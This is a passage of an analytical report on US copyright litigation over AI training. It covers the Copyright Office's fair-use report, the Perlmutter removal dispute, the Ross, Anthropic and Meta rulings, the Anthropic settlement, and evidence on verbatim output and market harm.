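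The law professors Samuelson, Sag and Sprigman had warned the Office against making lawful access a fixed requirement, partly because a ban on academic research with illegal collections would do little for copyright owners. The Office's wording does not rule out such research. The Office also judged the assembly of a training collection by what the developer meant to do with it, which is close to OpenAI's argument that downloading and training were a single use. That could help OpenAI, though the piracy would still count against the company.

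The Office expected the second factor to weigh against training on novels, music and unpublished work. On the third, it thought developers had a weaker justification than Google for copying whole books, because a search tool must scan a page to find a phrase in it, whereas a general-purpose model does not need any particular book. But it accepted that current models may need enormous numbers of entire works. The third factor may not count against the developer if the purpose is transformative and the public sees little of the text.

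### Three kinds of market harm

The Office divided harm under the fourth factor into lost sales, market dilution and lost licence fees.

Copyright owners lose sales most obviously when a model gives users close copies of a work, or when a developer builds its library from pirated books it would otherwise have had to buy. The Office thought the loss was especially clear for collections made specifically to train AI, because developers are their main or only customers. It also counted retrieval as a source of lost sales, since a reader satisfied with a chatbot's summary may not pay for the article.

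The Office admitted that market dilution was "uncharted territory". It reasoned that section 107 refers to any "effect" on the market for a work, and that large numbers of AI-generated romance novels would reduce sales of the human-written ones on which the model had trained. It also counted imitation of an author's style as dilution, although copyright does not protect style as such. A judge endorsed a similar theory in the Meta case the following month.

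One of the Office's examples is weak evidence that real listeners would choose AI music over the songs the AI was trained on. The Office cited a musician whom prosecutors had charged with taking more than $10 million in royalties by fraudulently streaming thousands of AI-generated songs. That money came out of a pool shared with other musicians, but the scheme depended on fraudulent streaming.

For lost licence fees, the Office applied the *Texaco* test, which excludes purely theoretical markets. The fourth factor would weigh against unlicensed copying where developers can buy suitable licences, but may favour fair use where the obstacles to licensing are insurmountable, because there is then no working market to harm. A record label could therefore win on this point while someone who posted a restaurant review would lose. The test helps owners who organise to sell licences, which may be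 one reason industry groups were keen to tell the Office about their deals.

The Office found strong claims of public benefit on both sides and concluded that they did not change the balance. It also did not accept that protecting small developers was a reason to find fair use. It wrote that rich companies will always find licences easier to afford, and that antitrust law is the better tool if those companies abuse their position. The Justice Department later used both arguments, public benefit and the protection of small developers, in OpenAI's favour.

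### The two ends of the range

The Office expected some training to be fair use and some not. At one end, it considered non-commercial research or analysis likely to be fair if it does not allow the model to reproduce parts of the works. At the other, it considered training unlikely to be fair when a developer copies expressive works from pirate sources to generate unrestricted, competing content, though it could reasonably have bought licences.

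The second example is so extreme that few developers would say it describes them. But the U.S. Copyright Office made a broader claim in its conclusion, writing that commercial use of "vast troves" of works to produce competing expressive content "goes beyond established fair use boundaries", especially where the developer got the works illegally. Piracy is part of the definition in the example but only an aggravating factor in the conclusion, which also leaves out the availability of licences. A court that followed the conclusion would rule against many more developers than one that followed the example.

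ChatGPT falls somewhere between the two ends. OpenAI sells it and trained early models on pirated books, but people use it for many tasks that don't compete with anyone's writing, and it has filters against copying.

### Advice to let the market develop

Despite its doubts about fair use, the Office advised "allowing the licensing market to continue to develop without government intervention" rather than asking Congress to make developers pay. Voluntary deals were growing quickly, and few commenters wanted the law changed. The Office thought such deals most practical for popular music, stock photographs and other large catalogues with few owners. It was less hopeful about material such as blog posts and personal photographs, whose owners are hard to find and may never have meant to sell anything.

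The Copyright Office advised against compulsory licensing, in which the law fixes the terms and owners cannot refuse, because royalty rates set early could become almost impossible to change. If voluntary deals failed for some kinds of work, it preferred extended collective licensing. Under that system, an authorised body negotiates for a whole sector, including owners who never joined it, but any owner may license separately. The Office considered opt-out rules inconsistent with the principle that copying requires consent.

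Ten months after the Copyright Office told Congress to hold off, the White House gave similar advice, despite taking nearly the opposite view of the law. Both were also interested in antitrust protection for copyright owners who bargain together.

### The removals of May 2025

The Trump administration fired the Librarian of Congress, Carla Hayden, the day before the report came out and reportedly fired Perlmutter the day after, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Weighs in on AI and Fair Use* (2025). Perlmutter's office said the White House emailed her that her position was "terminated effective immediately", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Supreme Court Won't Immediately Let Trump Fire Copyright Office Head*. Trump named Todd Blanche, then Deputy Attorney General, as Acting Librarian, and the administration appointed an Acting Register.

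The sentence that Perlmutter's office quoted from the email contains no reason for firing her. Perlmutter claims that Trump fired her because he disapproved of her advice to Congress on AI. The timing supports her claim, and a White House that wanted developers to train freely would have had grounds to dislike the report. But this evidence is circumstantial, and Trump had not yet taken a public position on fair use. The report cannot explain Hayden's dismissal unless the White House knew about it in advance. Hayden's dismissal may also have prompted the Office to release the report before it was finished, though the Office gave a different explanation.

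In *Slaughter, Cook, and Perlmutter*, the law professor Blake Reid (2026) also connected the case to AI, writing at the start of July that the administration seemed to have lost interest in the lawsuit as the dispute over AI and fair use faded. The administration later renewed its effort to remove Perlmutter, which suggests that it also has other reasons for wanting control of the office.

### Perlmutter's lawsuit

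Perlmutter sued, arguing that the President could not remove her or appoint an acting Librarian in the way he had. A federal trial court in Washington refused to reinstate her while the case continued. A divided appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, reversed that decision because of what it called a "genuinely extraordinary situation", according to IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Scraps Trump’s Bid to Oust Perlmutter for Now* (2026).

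In October 2025 the administration asked the Supreme Court to suspend the order that kept her in office. On 26 November the justices put off a decision until they had considered two other disputes over presidential firings, although Justice Clarence Thomas would have granted the request at once, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Lets Copyright Office Head Stay in Job for Now* (2025). They denied the request on 30 June 2026 in an unsigned, two-sentence order. The order leaves open whether Trump can remove Library of Congress officials, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court says Library of Congress official can stay in job* (2026).

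The case then continued in both lower courts. The trial judge, Timothy Kelly, asked both sides for further arguments on summary judgment. By early October the administration was again urging the D.C. Circuit to let it remove Perlmutter during the appeal, according to Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*. As of early December 2026, the appeals court does not appear to have ruled on that request, so she remains Register for now.

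### Does the Library belong to the executive branch?

The Copyright Office is part of the Library of Congress, which formally belongs to the legislative branch. But the President chooses the Librarian, with the Senate's consent, and the Librarian appoints the Register.

Perlmutter relies mainly on that chain of appointment. Her lawyers argue that only the Librarian can remove her and that Blanche was not lawfully Acting Librarian, according to Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Supreme Court Leaves in Place Injunction* (2026). The Federal Vacancies Reform Act lets a President fill some senior posts temporarily without Senate confirmation. If it does not cover the Library, Blanche had no authority over her. Reid considers this her strongest argument.

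The administration relies on the Constitution. The U.S. Solicitor General's *Application to Stay the Interlocutory Injunction* (2025) described the Register as one of the "executive officers" whom the President has power to remove. On this view, her status depends on the work she does, even if the Library of Congress's name suggests that she belongs to the legislative branch. Her office advises Congress, which is not obviously executive work, but it also helps make rules on when people may break digital locks and houses the Copyright Claims Board, which decides small disputes.

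The Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, about the Federal Trade Commission, probably helps the administration. As Reid reads it, the Court treated both rulemaking and deciding cases inside an agency as executive functions. The Court did not say how much executive work makes a mixed office executive, the question that had split the appeals judges.

In *Trump v. Cook*, the Court protected a Federal Reserve governor for now, but Reid doubts that this helps Perlmutter much. No law limits the President's power to dismiss the Librarian, and in Reid's view the Library's independence has always depended on presidents choosing not to interfere.

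Choosing a remedy is also difficult. If the Register's mix of duties is unconstitutional, a court could either give the President power to remove her or take the executive duties away from her office. Reid thinks taking the duties away might wreck the copyright registration system, and guesses that the justices avoided the issue partly because they liked neither option.

Even if Perlmutter wins, a new Librarian confirmed by the Senate could lawfully dismiss her on their first day. A bill that the House passed in June 2026 would make the Register a presidential appointee, according to a Techdirt article by Joe Mullin.

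### How much weight the report carries

The final version of part 3 does not seem to have appeared, about nineteen months after the Office promised it. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2026) treated publication as only a possibility in July 2026 and again in September. The reason for the delay is unclear. The Office has released other work in the meantime, including a June 2026 study of authors who register copyrights, according to the Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from June 2026* (2026). A final version would have to address the court rulings since May 2025, and that may make it hard for the Office to keep its promise of no substantive changes.

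Even a final version would not bind a judge. Until 2024, courts often had to accept a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, though an agency's reasoning may still persuade a judge. Even before that ruling, courts were unlikely to defer in this way to a report advising Congress.

The Justice Department cited *Loper Bright* in a footnote to argue that the court owes the Register's views no deference. *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* (Albanese, 2026) called the footnote "curt". Judge Stein doesn't have to defer to the department's brief either.

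The Office's reading has the advantage of a long public inquiry, and it covers licensing and piracy much more fully. Courts may still disagree with it, despite the Office's expertise. The Office helped prepare the federal government's briefs in the Oracle and *Warhol* cases at the Supreme Court, where the side the government supported lost the first and won the second.

In the same footnote, the U.S. Department of Justice called the Register's reasoning on dilution "threadbare" and said it ignored the cases that require courts to examine each use separately. The charge of ignoring cases is unfair to the report as a whole, because the Office quoted that rule from *Warhol* and listed several cases that apply it. The "threadbare" charge has more substance, because the Office cited no decision that had adopted market dilution and relied mostly on the statute's wording and on what creators had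 told it. The department also mentioned that Perlmutter was challenging her removal, which has no bearing on whether she is right about dilution.

The news publishers are correct that the department did not engage with the report, apart from that footnote. Lowenstein Sandler expects a final version would help rights holders in court, including those trying to overturn rulings in developers' favor. Others distrust the Office. Mullin thinks it "has not been a neutral advocate" in copyright policy and bungled its report on AI.

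Parts of the report are also awkward for the publishers, since OpenAI can quote the Office's view that general-purpose training will often be transformative. The publishers may get more from the report's treatment of retrieval, because the Office was more sceptical of chatbots that fetch and summarise news than of training in general. The Justice Department offered Stein no argument against that view.

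## Does training serve a new purpose? The Ross and Anthropic rulings

Copyright owners had filed 128 lawsuits against AI companies in the United States by 19 July 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of US Copyright Litigation v. AI companies* (2026). That was about 50% more than the 85 American suits in the blog's February count, *Latest World Map of Copyright Suits v. AI cos* (2026), which also listed 27 in other countries. CMS, a law firm, had counted a little over 40 American suits in mid-2025. The July map lists each complaint separately, including those that Judge Stein is hearing together in Manhattan, and some of the suits are mainly about collecting data.

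Few of these suits have produced a ruling on fair use. The judges who have ruled disagree on whether to assess training by itself or by the product it serves, as do the Justice Department and the Copyright Office. The department argued for assessing training by itself in its brief of 1 September 2026. Four weeks later, a federal appeals court looked mainly at the product.

### How Westlaw's headnotes reached Ross

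Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database that lawyers use to find court opinions. Nobody owns the opinions, but Westlaw's editors add headnotes, which are short statements of the points of law in each one. Each headnote links to the passage it is based on. Editors usually follow the court's language and try to stay within 800 characters, but each note has to make sense to someone who hasn't read the opinion. These details come from the appeals court's decision in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc.* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026).

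Ross Intelligence began when three computer science students at the University of Toronto entered an IBM competition with an idea for a program that would answer legal questions in ordinary English. The company had about ten million court opinions to search, but it lacked examples to teach the program which passages answer which questions. According to Thomson Reuters, it refused Ross's request for a licence to train on Westlaw's material (Loeb & Loeb, *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, 2025).

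Ross then hired LegalEase Solutions, which wrote about 25,000 training memos with a subcontractor's help. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, marked as great, good, topical or irrelevant answers. The drafters turned thousands of Westlaw headnotes into questions because this was "an easy way" to frame them. The passage they marked as great was usually the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross therefore benefited from the Westlaw editors' wording and their judgement about which passage mattered.

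Ross converted the memos into a form its program could read and trained the program to recognise a good answer. Customers typed a question and received extracts from public court opinions, and never saw a headnote. Ross advertised the product as a competitor to Westlaw at similar prices. Its executives hoped it would be a substitute for Westlaw, and some law firms switched.

Ross's own expert identified 2,830 headnotes that closely resembled the memo questions but differed significantly from the opinions. The trial judge compared them himself and found that, for 2,243 of them, no reasonable juror could doubt that the drafters had copied Westlaw.

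### Judge Bibas changes his mind

Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and Ross closed its service the following year, blaming the cost of the lawsuit. The case went to Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting temporarily in the trial court in Delaware. In 2023 he left most of it for a jury because the facts were in dispute. He reversed that decision in February 2025, in *Memorandum Opinion* (Bibas, 2025).

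Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training* describes the Ross ruling as the first by a US court on whether training AI on copyrighted work was fair use. Bibas had come to think that fair use was a question for the judge, the legal news site Above the Law reported. He found that the first and fourth fair use factors favoured Thomson Reuters and the other two favoured Ross.

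On the first factor, the judge held that Ross's use was commercial and not transformative, because Ross had used the headnotes to build a competing research tool. On the fourth, he found harm to the market for legal research, where Ross meant to replace Westlaw, and to a possible market for data to train legal AI, according to Carlton Fields' *Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use*.

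Ross argued that its product would help the public find the law. Bibas answered that the public could already read the opinions and had no right to Thomson Reuters's summaries of them, and that Ross could have paid someone to write new ones. He also limited his ruling to non-generative AI, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit noted. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, called the technology "a decidedly niche application" and wrote that attention was already moving to what the decision meant for generative models.

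The ruling left the other disputed headnotes for trial, along with whether the copyright in any of the 2,243 had expired. Both sides asked for an appeal before the trial.

### What the Third Circuit held

The Third Circuit, the appeals court in Philadelphia, heard the case on 11 June 2026. Ross's lawyer told the judges that the ruling against his client "brings into question the core technology of the AI revolution", according to the transcript (Third Circuit, 2026). He relied on the court's April decision about UpCodes, a website that lets people search building codes. UpCodes had republished, word for word, technical standards that lawmakers had made part of those codes. The court thought this was probably fair use, because the site was telling people "only what the law is".

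The UpCodes decision shows that a search service can copy text exactly and still have a new purpose. But a headnote is an editor's account of the law, which nobody has to obey. The organisation that owned the standards also failed to prove that UpCodes was taking its market, while Thomson Reuters could point to customers who had left. At the hearing, Ross conceded that "at some level" its product and Westlaw were the same to a user, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*.

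When Ross told the judges about the Justice Department's brief in September, Thomson Reuters replied that the brief did not support Ross's defence, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*.

On 29 September the court ruled for Thomson Reuters. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use of them was not fair use, because Ross "aspired to be a direct competitor" and used them "for a highly similar purpose".

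*Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) explains how the judges assessed the purpose of Ross's use. Ross argued that Westlaw shows headnotes to lawyers, whereas Ross only fed them into a training process. The judges accepted that this was "arguably" a slight difference, but they looked at what the process was for. Because Westlaw uses headnotes to help people find relevant law, and Ross used them to build a product that did the same, they considered the use "minimally transformative, at best".

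The judges also rejected Ross's two main comparisons. Google had scanned books for a search tool that could lead readers to buy them, but Ross wanted lawyers to leave Westlaw. In the software cases, companies copied code because they had no other way to reach the parts that copyright does not protect. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," the court wrote, and Ross could have written its questions from ten million free opinions.

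An AI developer has a better argument, which is that it needs more text than any free collection can supply. But the publishers' objection that the developer doesn't need any particular article still applies.

The appeals court agreed with Bibas that the second factor slightly favoured Ross, because the headnotes were published and largely factual. It disagreed with him on the third, which he had decided for Ross because the public never saw the headnotes. The judges asked instead whether Ross had taken more than it needed, and found that it had. Ross pointed out that it took only 0.08 percent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. That is about 22,000, ten times the number in the ruling, so Ross was presumably counting every headnote in dispute. The judges replied that each headnote is a complete work.

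The Justice Department treats the third fair use factor as mainly about how much of a work reaches the public. If other courts follow the Third Circuit in Ross, AI developers will not win on that factor just by keeping their copies from the public.

On the fourth factor, the court ruled against Ross because Ross was building a substitute for Westlaw in the same market. Some accounts describe a much broader ruling. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) says the court barred training wherever a market for licences exists or is emerging. But Montgomery-Reeves's statement of the holding rests on direct competition and a similar purpose, and does not mention licences.

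The broader reading may come from Bibas's second market, the one for training data. Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model* also lists harm to a licensing market among the arguments on appeal. But counting lost licence fees against a company that was building a rival product is very different from a rule that a use can't be fair if a licence is available. This case would also be odd support for such a rule, since Thomson Reuters had refused to sell Ross a licence.

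The court was also careful to distinguish Ross's program from generative AI. Montgomery-Reeves wrote that the program "would not create any new expression" and only returned passages from existing opinions. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court "went out of its way" to draw this distinction, but that copyright lawyers expected other parties to test its reasoning almost at once. The distinction doesn't clearly favour either side. A chatbot that writes new text has a better claim to a new purpose than Ross's program had, but it can also produce text that competes with the works it was trained on, or repeats them.

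Reactions were predictably divided. The Copyright Alliance's position is clear from the title of its article by Madigan (2026), *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) accused the judges of doing fair use a disservice and getting the merger doctrine wrong. Under that doctrine, copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. The merger complaint is harder to sustain for these 2,243 headnotes, because Bibas had selected them for differing from the courts' own wording. The appeals court did not decide whether a headnote that copies an opinion word for word would qualify for copyright protection.

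The decision may not be final. In November Ross asked all the active judges of the Third Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. If they agree to rehear it, the September opinion would normally no longer have legal effect.

### Anthropic's bought and pirated books

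On 23 June 2025, between the two Ross rulings, Judge William Alsup in San Francisco reached a very different conclusion about books. Three writers, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, had sued Anthropic for using their work to train Claude. Alsup divided Anthropic's copies into groups and judged each group by what the company had done with it.

In 2021 and 2022 Anthropic downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate sources, at least five million of them from Library Genesis. Later it spent many millions of dollars on printed books, often second-hand, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. It put the downloaded and scanned files into a central library that it meant to keep permanently, and chose sets of books from it to train particular models.

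Alsup held that the training was fair use and called it "exceedingly transformative". The writers argued that Claude had absorbed their creative expression as well as facts. Alsup was willing to assume that the models had memorised a great deal, but the writers had not alleged that Claude gave users infringing copies of their books. Anthropic had put software between the model and its users to prevent this. Alsup wrote that the writers would have "a different case" if infringing text had reached users.

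Alsup also approved Anthropic's scanning of printed books. The company had bought each copy, destroyed it and kept one digital version in its place, which took up less space and was easier to search. It had not shared the scans with anyone else. Alsup treated the scanning as a change of format and did not need to rely on the later training to justify it.

Alsup treated the pirated library differently. Anthropic argued that it had downloaded the books for training, so the transformative purpose should cover the downloads too. Alsup found that the company had also wanted a general library. It kept books after deciding not to train on them, and might never have trained on some of them. People ordinarily build a library by buying books, so these copies replaced purchases. Alsup refused to excuse them and ordered a trial on damages.

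In a passage that his decision did not depend on, Alsup also doubted that a developer could ever justify downloading a book from a pirate site when it could have bought it, even if it trained on the copy immediately and then deleted it. OpenAI's defence that it downloaded books only to train on them addresses Alsup's main reason but not this one.

Alsup ruled for Anthropic on the training and against it on the pirated copies in its library. Some summaries confuse the two holdings, including The Final Column's *AI Copyright Litigation Tracker* (2025), which says he ruled that training with pirated materials was infringement. Under his reasoning, a developer could avoid liability by buying one second-hand copy of each book. He had no occasion to decide what counts as lawful access to a news article that anyone can open in a browser.

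### The $1.5 billion settlement

In July 2025 Alsup allowed the three writers to represent other owners of the pirated books. This exposed Anthropic to statutory damages for every eligible work, and the company agreed to settle in August, before the trial.

The final class list had 482,460 works, far fewer than seven million. Many of the files were duplicates, and the class covered only books that had a standard identifying number and that their owners had registered with the Copyright Office in time. (Under the Copyright Act, an owner who registers too late generally cannot claim statutory damages.) Dividing $1.5 billion by 482,460 gives $3,109 a work before lawyers' fees, which is usually reported as about $3,000.

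| Amount per work | Total for 482,460 works |
|---|---|
| $750, the ordinary statutory minimum | $362 million |
| $3,109, the settlement | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000, the ordinary maximum | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000, the maximum for wilful infringement | $72.4 billion |

Anthropic paid about 2 percent of the maximum statutory damages for wilful infringement. Both sides had reason to settle, because a jury could have awarded the writers much less, or more than any company of Anthropic's size could pay. Even the minimum damages would have come to $5.25 billion if all seven million copies had counted as separate works.

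The company agreed to pay $300 million in October 2025, another $300 million on final approval, and $450 million each in September 2026 and September 2027, according to The Final Column. The company also agreed to destroy the pirated files. Alsup gave preliminary approval on 25 September 2025, and the case later passed to Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín. Mills dates the final approval to July 2026, but that date may be unreliable because the same article misdescribes the Ross ruling.

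The settlement is a poor guide for developers that train on unlicensed material, although Mills also calls it a benchmark for them. Anthropic had already won on training, and the money compensated owners for pirated copies. The settlement covered only past conduct, gave Anthropic no licence for future training and left owners free to sue over Claude's answers. A writer whose book Anthropic had bought and scanned received nothing for that copy.

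The settlement showed other plaintiffs that suing over how a company acquired works can be worth more than suing over training. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, an adult film company has sued Meta for copying at least 2,396 of its films, apparently after learning of Meta's downloading from evidence in the authors' case. The maximum statutory damages for wilful infringement of that many films would be about $359 million, and the company could win them even if training is fair use.

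The way Ross sought access to Westlaw also mattered a little in its case. Brinsa describes a footnote in which the judges said Ross had tried to get in with an investor's login after learning that this broke Westlaw's terms, and that one employee had posed as a solo lawyer. The judges wrote that, to whatever extent good faith still matters in fair use, it counted against Ross. Anthropic faced a far more serious consequence because Alsup treated its pirated library as a separate infringement, while Ross's methods were only one consideration among several.

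### Reading and learning

Alsup compared training AI to people reading books, remembering them and drawing on them when they write, a comparison that Trump and the Justice Department later used too. He wrote that charging people each time they did so "would be unthinkable". He returned to the comparison when he considered harm to the market. The writers feared a flood of competing books, and Alsup replied that this was no different from complaining about teaching schoolchildren to write well.

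Judge Vince Chhabria, who decided the Meta case two days after Alsup's order, objected to what the second use of the comparison implied about competition. He wrote that teaching children to write is "not remotely like" making a product that one person could use to produce countless competing works in a tiny fraction of the usual time. He thought Alsup had used the analogy to dismiss the most important fair use factor. But Chhabria agreed that training was highly transformative.

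He was right about that. A school that teaches thirty children produces, at most, a few professional writers, each of whom needs months or years to finish a book. Once a developer has trained a model, millions of people can use it at once. Courts have never had to decide whether a class of schoolchildren would ruin the market for novels, so the law's tolerance of teaching them is weak evidence about how it should treat a model. The comparison also can't settle the separate question of whether competition on that scale counts as legal harm.

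The comparison works better on the first factor, where it supports a narrower point. Someone who studies a book to learn how to write isn't trying to replace that book, and a developer can say the same when its model produces something new. But even there, the comparison leaves out the fact that a developer, unlike a reader, makes copies.

Alsup saw part of this problem. He let Anthropic train on books as a reader learns from them, but this comparison didn't help Anthropic defend how it acquired them. He accepted that readers may have to pay to get a text in the first place, and he expected Anthropic to get its books the same way.

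The Ross case shows that learning from a work does not by itself excuse copying it. A lawyer who read Westlaw headnotes every day for ten years would become good at spotting the passage that answers a question, and she could start a rival service without owing Thomson Reuters anything for that skill. Ross's program acquired a similar skill from the same headnotes, but Ross's contractors had copied them to teach it, and Ross lost. Courts start from the copying and ask whether the developer's purpose excuses it, which depends partly on what the learning was for.

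### Can a court judge training alone?

Alsup's order partly supports the Justice Department's argument that a court should ignore ChatGPT's answers when it judges training. He judged each use of the books separately and emphatically found the training transformative. He also refused to count competition from new works that copied nothing.

But Alsup did consider outputs. He described the purpose of the copying as training models "to generate new text", which describes what the product does. He noted the software that kept infringing text from users, and he warned that infringing answers would have changed the case. The New York Times alleges that OpenAI's models give such answers. OpenAI's best reply under Alsup's approach is that they are rare, and it would need evidence about outputs to show this.

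Separating the uses also creates a risk for developers, because a court that considers the training copies separately may do the same with the downloads, which have no obvious new purpose of their own. Anthropic won on training but still paid $1.5 billion over its downloads. The department avoided this problem by taking no position on acquisition.

The Third Circuit's decision is much harder to reconcile with the department's argument. Ross's product never showed users any text that Thomson Reuters owned, so no output could have been substantially similar to a headnote. If a court had to judge training separately from the finished product, or could count harm only from similar outputs, Ross should have had a strong defence. But the judges considered the finished product and counted its competition with Westlaw as harm.

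OpenAI could still win under the Third Circuit's method of judging purpose by looking at the product. Westlaw and Ross did the same job for the same group of customers, while people use ChatGPT to translate letters, fix computer code and plan holidays. A judge might well find that ChatGPT's purpose is far removed from a newspaper's. The ruling therefore leaves room for the result the government wants in the New York case, but rejects the reasoning it wants Stein to use.

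Before the appeal, Jahner (2026) also noted in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that the Ross case involved material with little creativity, unlike many of the works in the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Novelists have a stronger claim on that point than Thomson Reuters had.

Products with a narrower purpose, such as music generators and fiction models like Databricks' StoryWriter, are more exposed. Independent musicians have brought a class action against Suno, which makes a song generator, for training on their recordings. Suno could argue that its songs are new, which Ross could not say of its extracts. The musicians could answer that their recordings and Suno's both exist for people to listen to, much as Westlaw and Ross's tool both existed to help lawyers find cases.

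Settlements may keep courts from deciding some of these questions. The July map shows that two of the three record companies suing Uncharted Labs, which makes the music generator Udio, had settled. Anthropic's settlement ended its case before an appeals court could review Alsup's view of training, so his order binds no other judge. The Third Circuit's opinion binds the federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands while it stands. Stein, in New York, may follow either ruling or neither.

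## What counts as harm to the market? The Meta ruling and the evidence

Ross was selling lawyers nearly the same service as Westlaw, and the Third Circuit treated that competition as harm to Westlaw's market. A chatbot trained on novels competes less obviously with any one of them, but courts still ask whether the training harms the novels' market. They do so under the fourth fair use factor, which the Supreme Court once called "undoubtedly the single most important element of fair use".

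If a developer downloads a little-known writer's romance novel, sold as a $5 e-book, from a pirate library and trains a model on it without asking her, the writer might lose money in three ways.

| Harm | How the novelist loses money | Who counts it | Who does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market substitution | A reader gets her novel, or a close copy, from the chatbot | Both sides, though the U.S. Department of Justice counts it only against outputs | Nobody |
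| Lost licence fees | The developer never pays her for permission to train | Rights holders; the Copyright Office, if a workable market for licences exists | OpenAI; Sag; the judges in the Anthropic and Meta cases |
| Market dilution | Readers buy machine-written romances that copy none of her wording | Rights holders; the Copyright Office; the judge in the Meta case | OpenAI; the U.S. Department of Justice; the judge in the Anthropic case |

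Judge Vince Chhabria went through all three in the Meta case.

### Why Meta won

Thirteen authors, including Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and Junot Díaz, sued Meta over its Llama models. Judge Chhabria of the Northern District of California ruled on 25 June 2025, and the facts here come from his opinion, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025).

Meta's staff wanted books because they are long, consistent and well written. The company tried to license them, but publishers generally didn't hold the rights to license books for training, and only one quoted a price. Meanwhile, Meta had downloaded Library Genesis, a pirate library, to test whether the books were useful. In spring 2023, after escalating the question to Mark Zuckerberg, it decided to train on those copies. It gave up on licences after finding that Library Genesis already had most of what certain publishers could offer. In all,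 Meta downloaded at least 666 copies of the plaintiffs' books.

Chhabria saw "no serious question" that the training was highly transformative, since people read the books for entertainment or education and use Llama to edit emails or translate. He considered the downloads in light of their purpose, which was training. The second factor favoured the authors. Chhabria rejected Meta's argument that it had copied the books only for their functional elements, as the game companies had done in the reverse engineering cases. He pointed out that a model learns from word order, word choice and grammar, which are how writers express themselves. Llama needed good writing, whereas Google's search tool would have worked just as well on books full of gibberish. He found that the third factor favoured Meta because a whole book trains a model better than half of one.

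The authors had to win decisively on the fourth factor because the first was so strongly against them. They argued that Llama could repeat their books and that Meta had cost them licence fees, and Chhabria called both arguments "clear losers". He thought a dilution argument might have won, but they had left it out of their complaint and their own motion for summary judgment. One of their experts briefly cited articles about AI-written books on Amazon. Meta's expert had found no discernible effect on the authors' sales in the period shortly after Llama 3's release.

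Chhabria set out what the authors would have needed to show:

- whether Llama itself could write competing books, or soon would;
- whether those books competed with the plaintiffs' own;
- how many sales they took;
- how the threat compared with a world in which developers could not copy the plaintiffs' books.

Although the developer has to prove fair use, the authors lost for lack of evidence. Chhabria found that Meta had produced some evidence of no harm and the authors had produced nothing to counter it. They asked him to infer harm, as the Second Circuit had done in *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024), but he declined. That case involved a website that let people download whole books free, so the judges had only to assume that some readers would take a free copy over a paid one. Chhabria would have had to assume that people would write books with Llama, that readers would choose them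 over these plaintiffs' books, and that training on copyrighted work had made Llama better at writing them.

The U.S. Copyright Office's official summary, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, lists the outcome as "Fair use found". That is accurate, but the decision was much narrower than it suggests. Judge Chhabria wrote that it showed only that "these plaintiffs made the wrong arguments" and had failed to build a record for the right one. It bound only the thirteen authors who sued. He expected that training on protected work without permission would be illegal in most cases, because no earlier use had been both so transformative and so capable of flooding a market. He allowed for exceptions, such as a non-profit model for medical research, or plaintiffs whose books AI is unlikely to replace. By his own account, though, this prediction rested largely on his general understanding of AI, and he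 had no trial record to test it against.

Two days later Chhabria also dismissed a claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, as Sookman (2025), a Canadian lawyer, reported. The authors still had a claim that Meta had distributed their books. Meta had used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that by default uploads pieces of a file to other users while downloading it. Neither side had asked for summary judgment on the distribution claim, so Meta could win on training and still owe damages for sharing. Dilution has since become a central argument in New York, where the authors suing OpenAI gathered the kind of evidence that Kadrey and the other plaintiffs had not.

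### Market substitution

The simplest way for the romance novelist to lose $5 is for a reader to get the text from a chatbot. Nobody doubts that this would count against the developer at the output stage, but people dispute how often it happens. For novels, the measured rates are very low.

In the Meta case, neither side's expert could get Llama to reproduce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the plaintiffs' books. The authors' expert reached that length in 60 percent of her tests, using the Llama model most prone to repetition. In the case against OpenAI, matches came to 0.00007 percent of the ChatGPT conversations that OpenAI's expert sampled and 0.00003 percent of those that the plaintiffs' expert sampled, according to OpenAI (2026). When the plaintiffs' expert deliberately tried to extract text, he got only three passages of more than 300 words, all from one book by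 George R.R. Martin.

Martin's fame probably explains this, and a little-known romance that few websites quote should be among the safest books. Google won its case even though its snippets could add up to 16 percent of a book, but Chhabria noted that a continuous block of that size would have been a very different matter.

These tests measured models only as the developers had set them up. *Alignment whack-a-mole* (2026) reports that further training can bring back word-for-word recall of copyrighted books. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues cite that paper among their own earlier work in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026). Meta lets the public download Llama, so its precautions may not survive changes other people make to the model.

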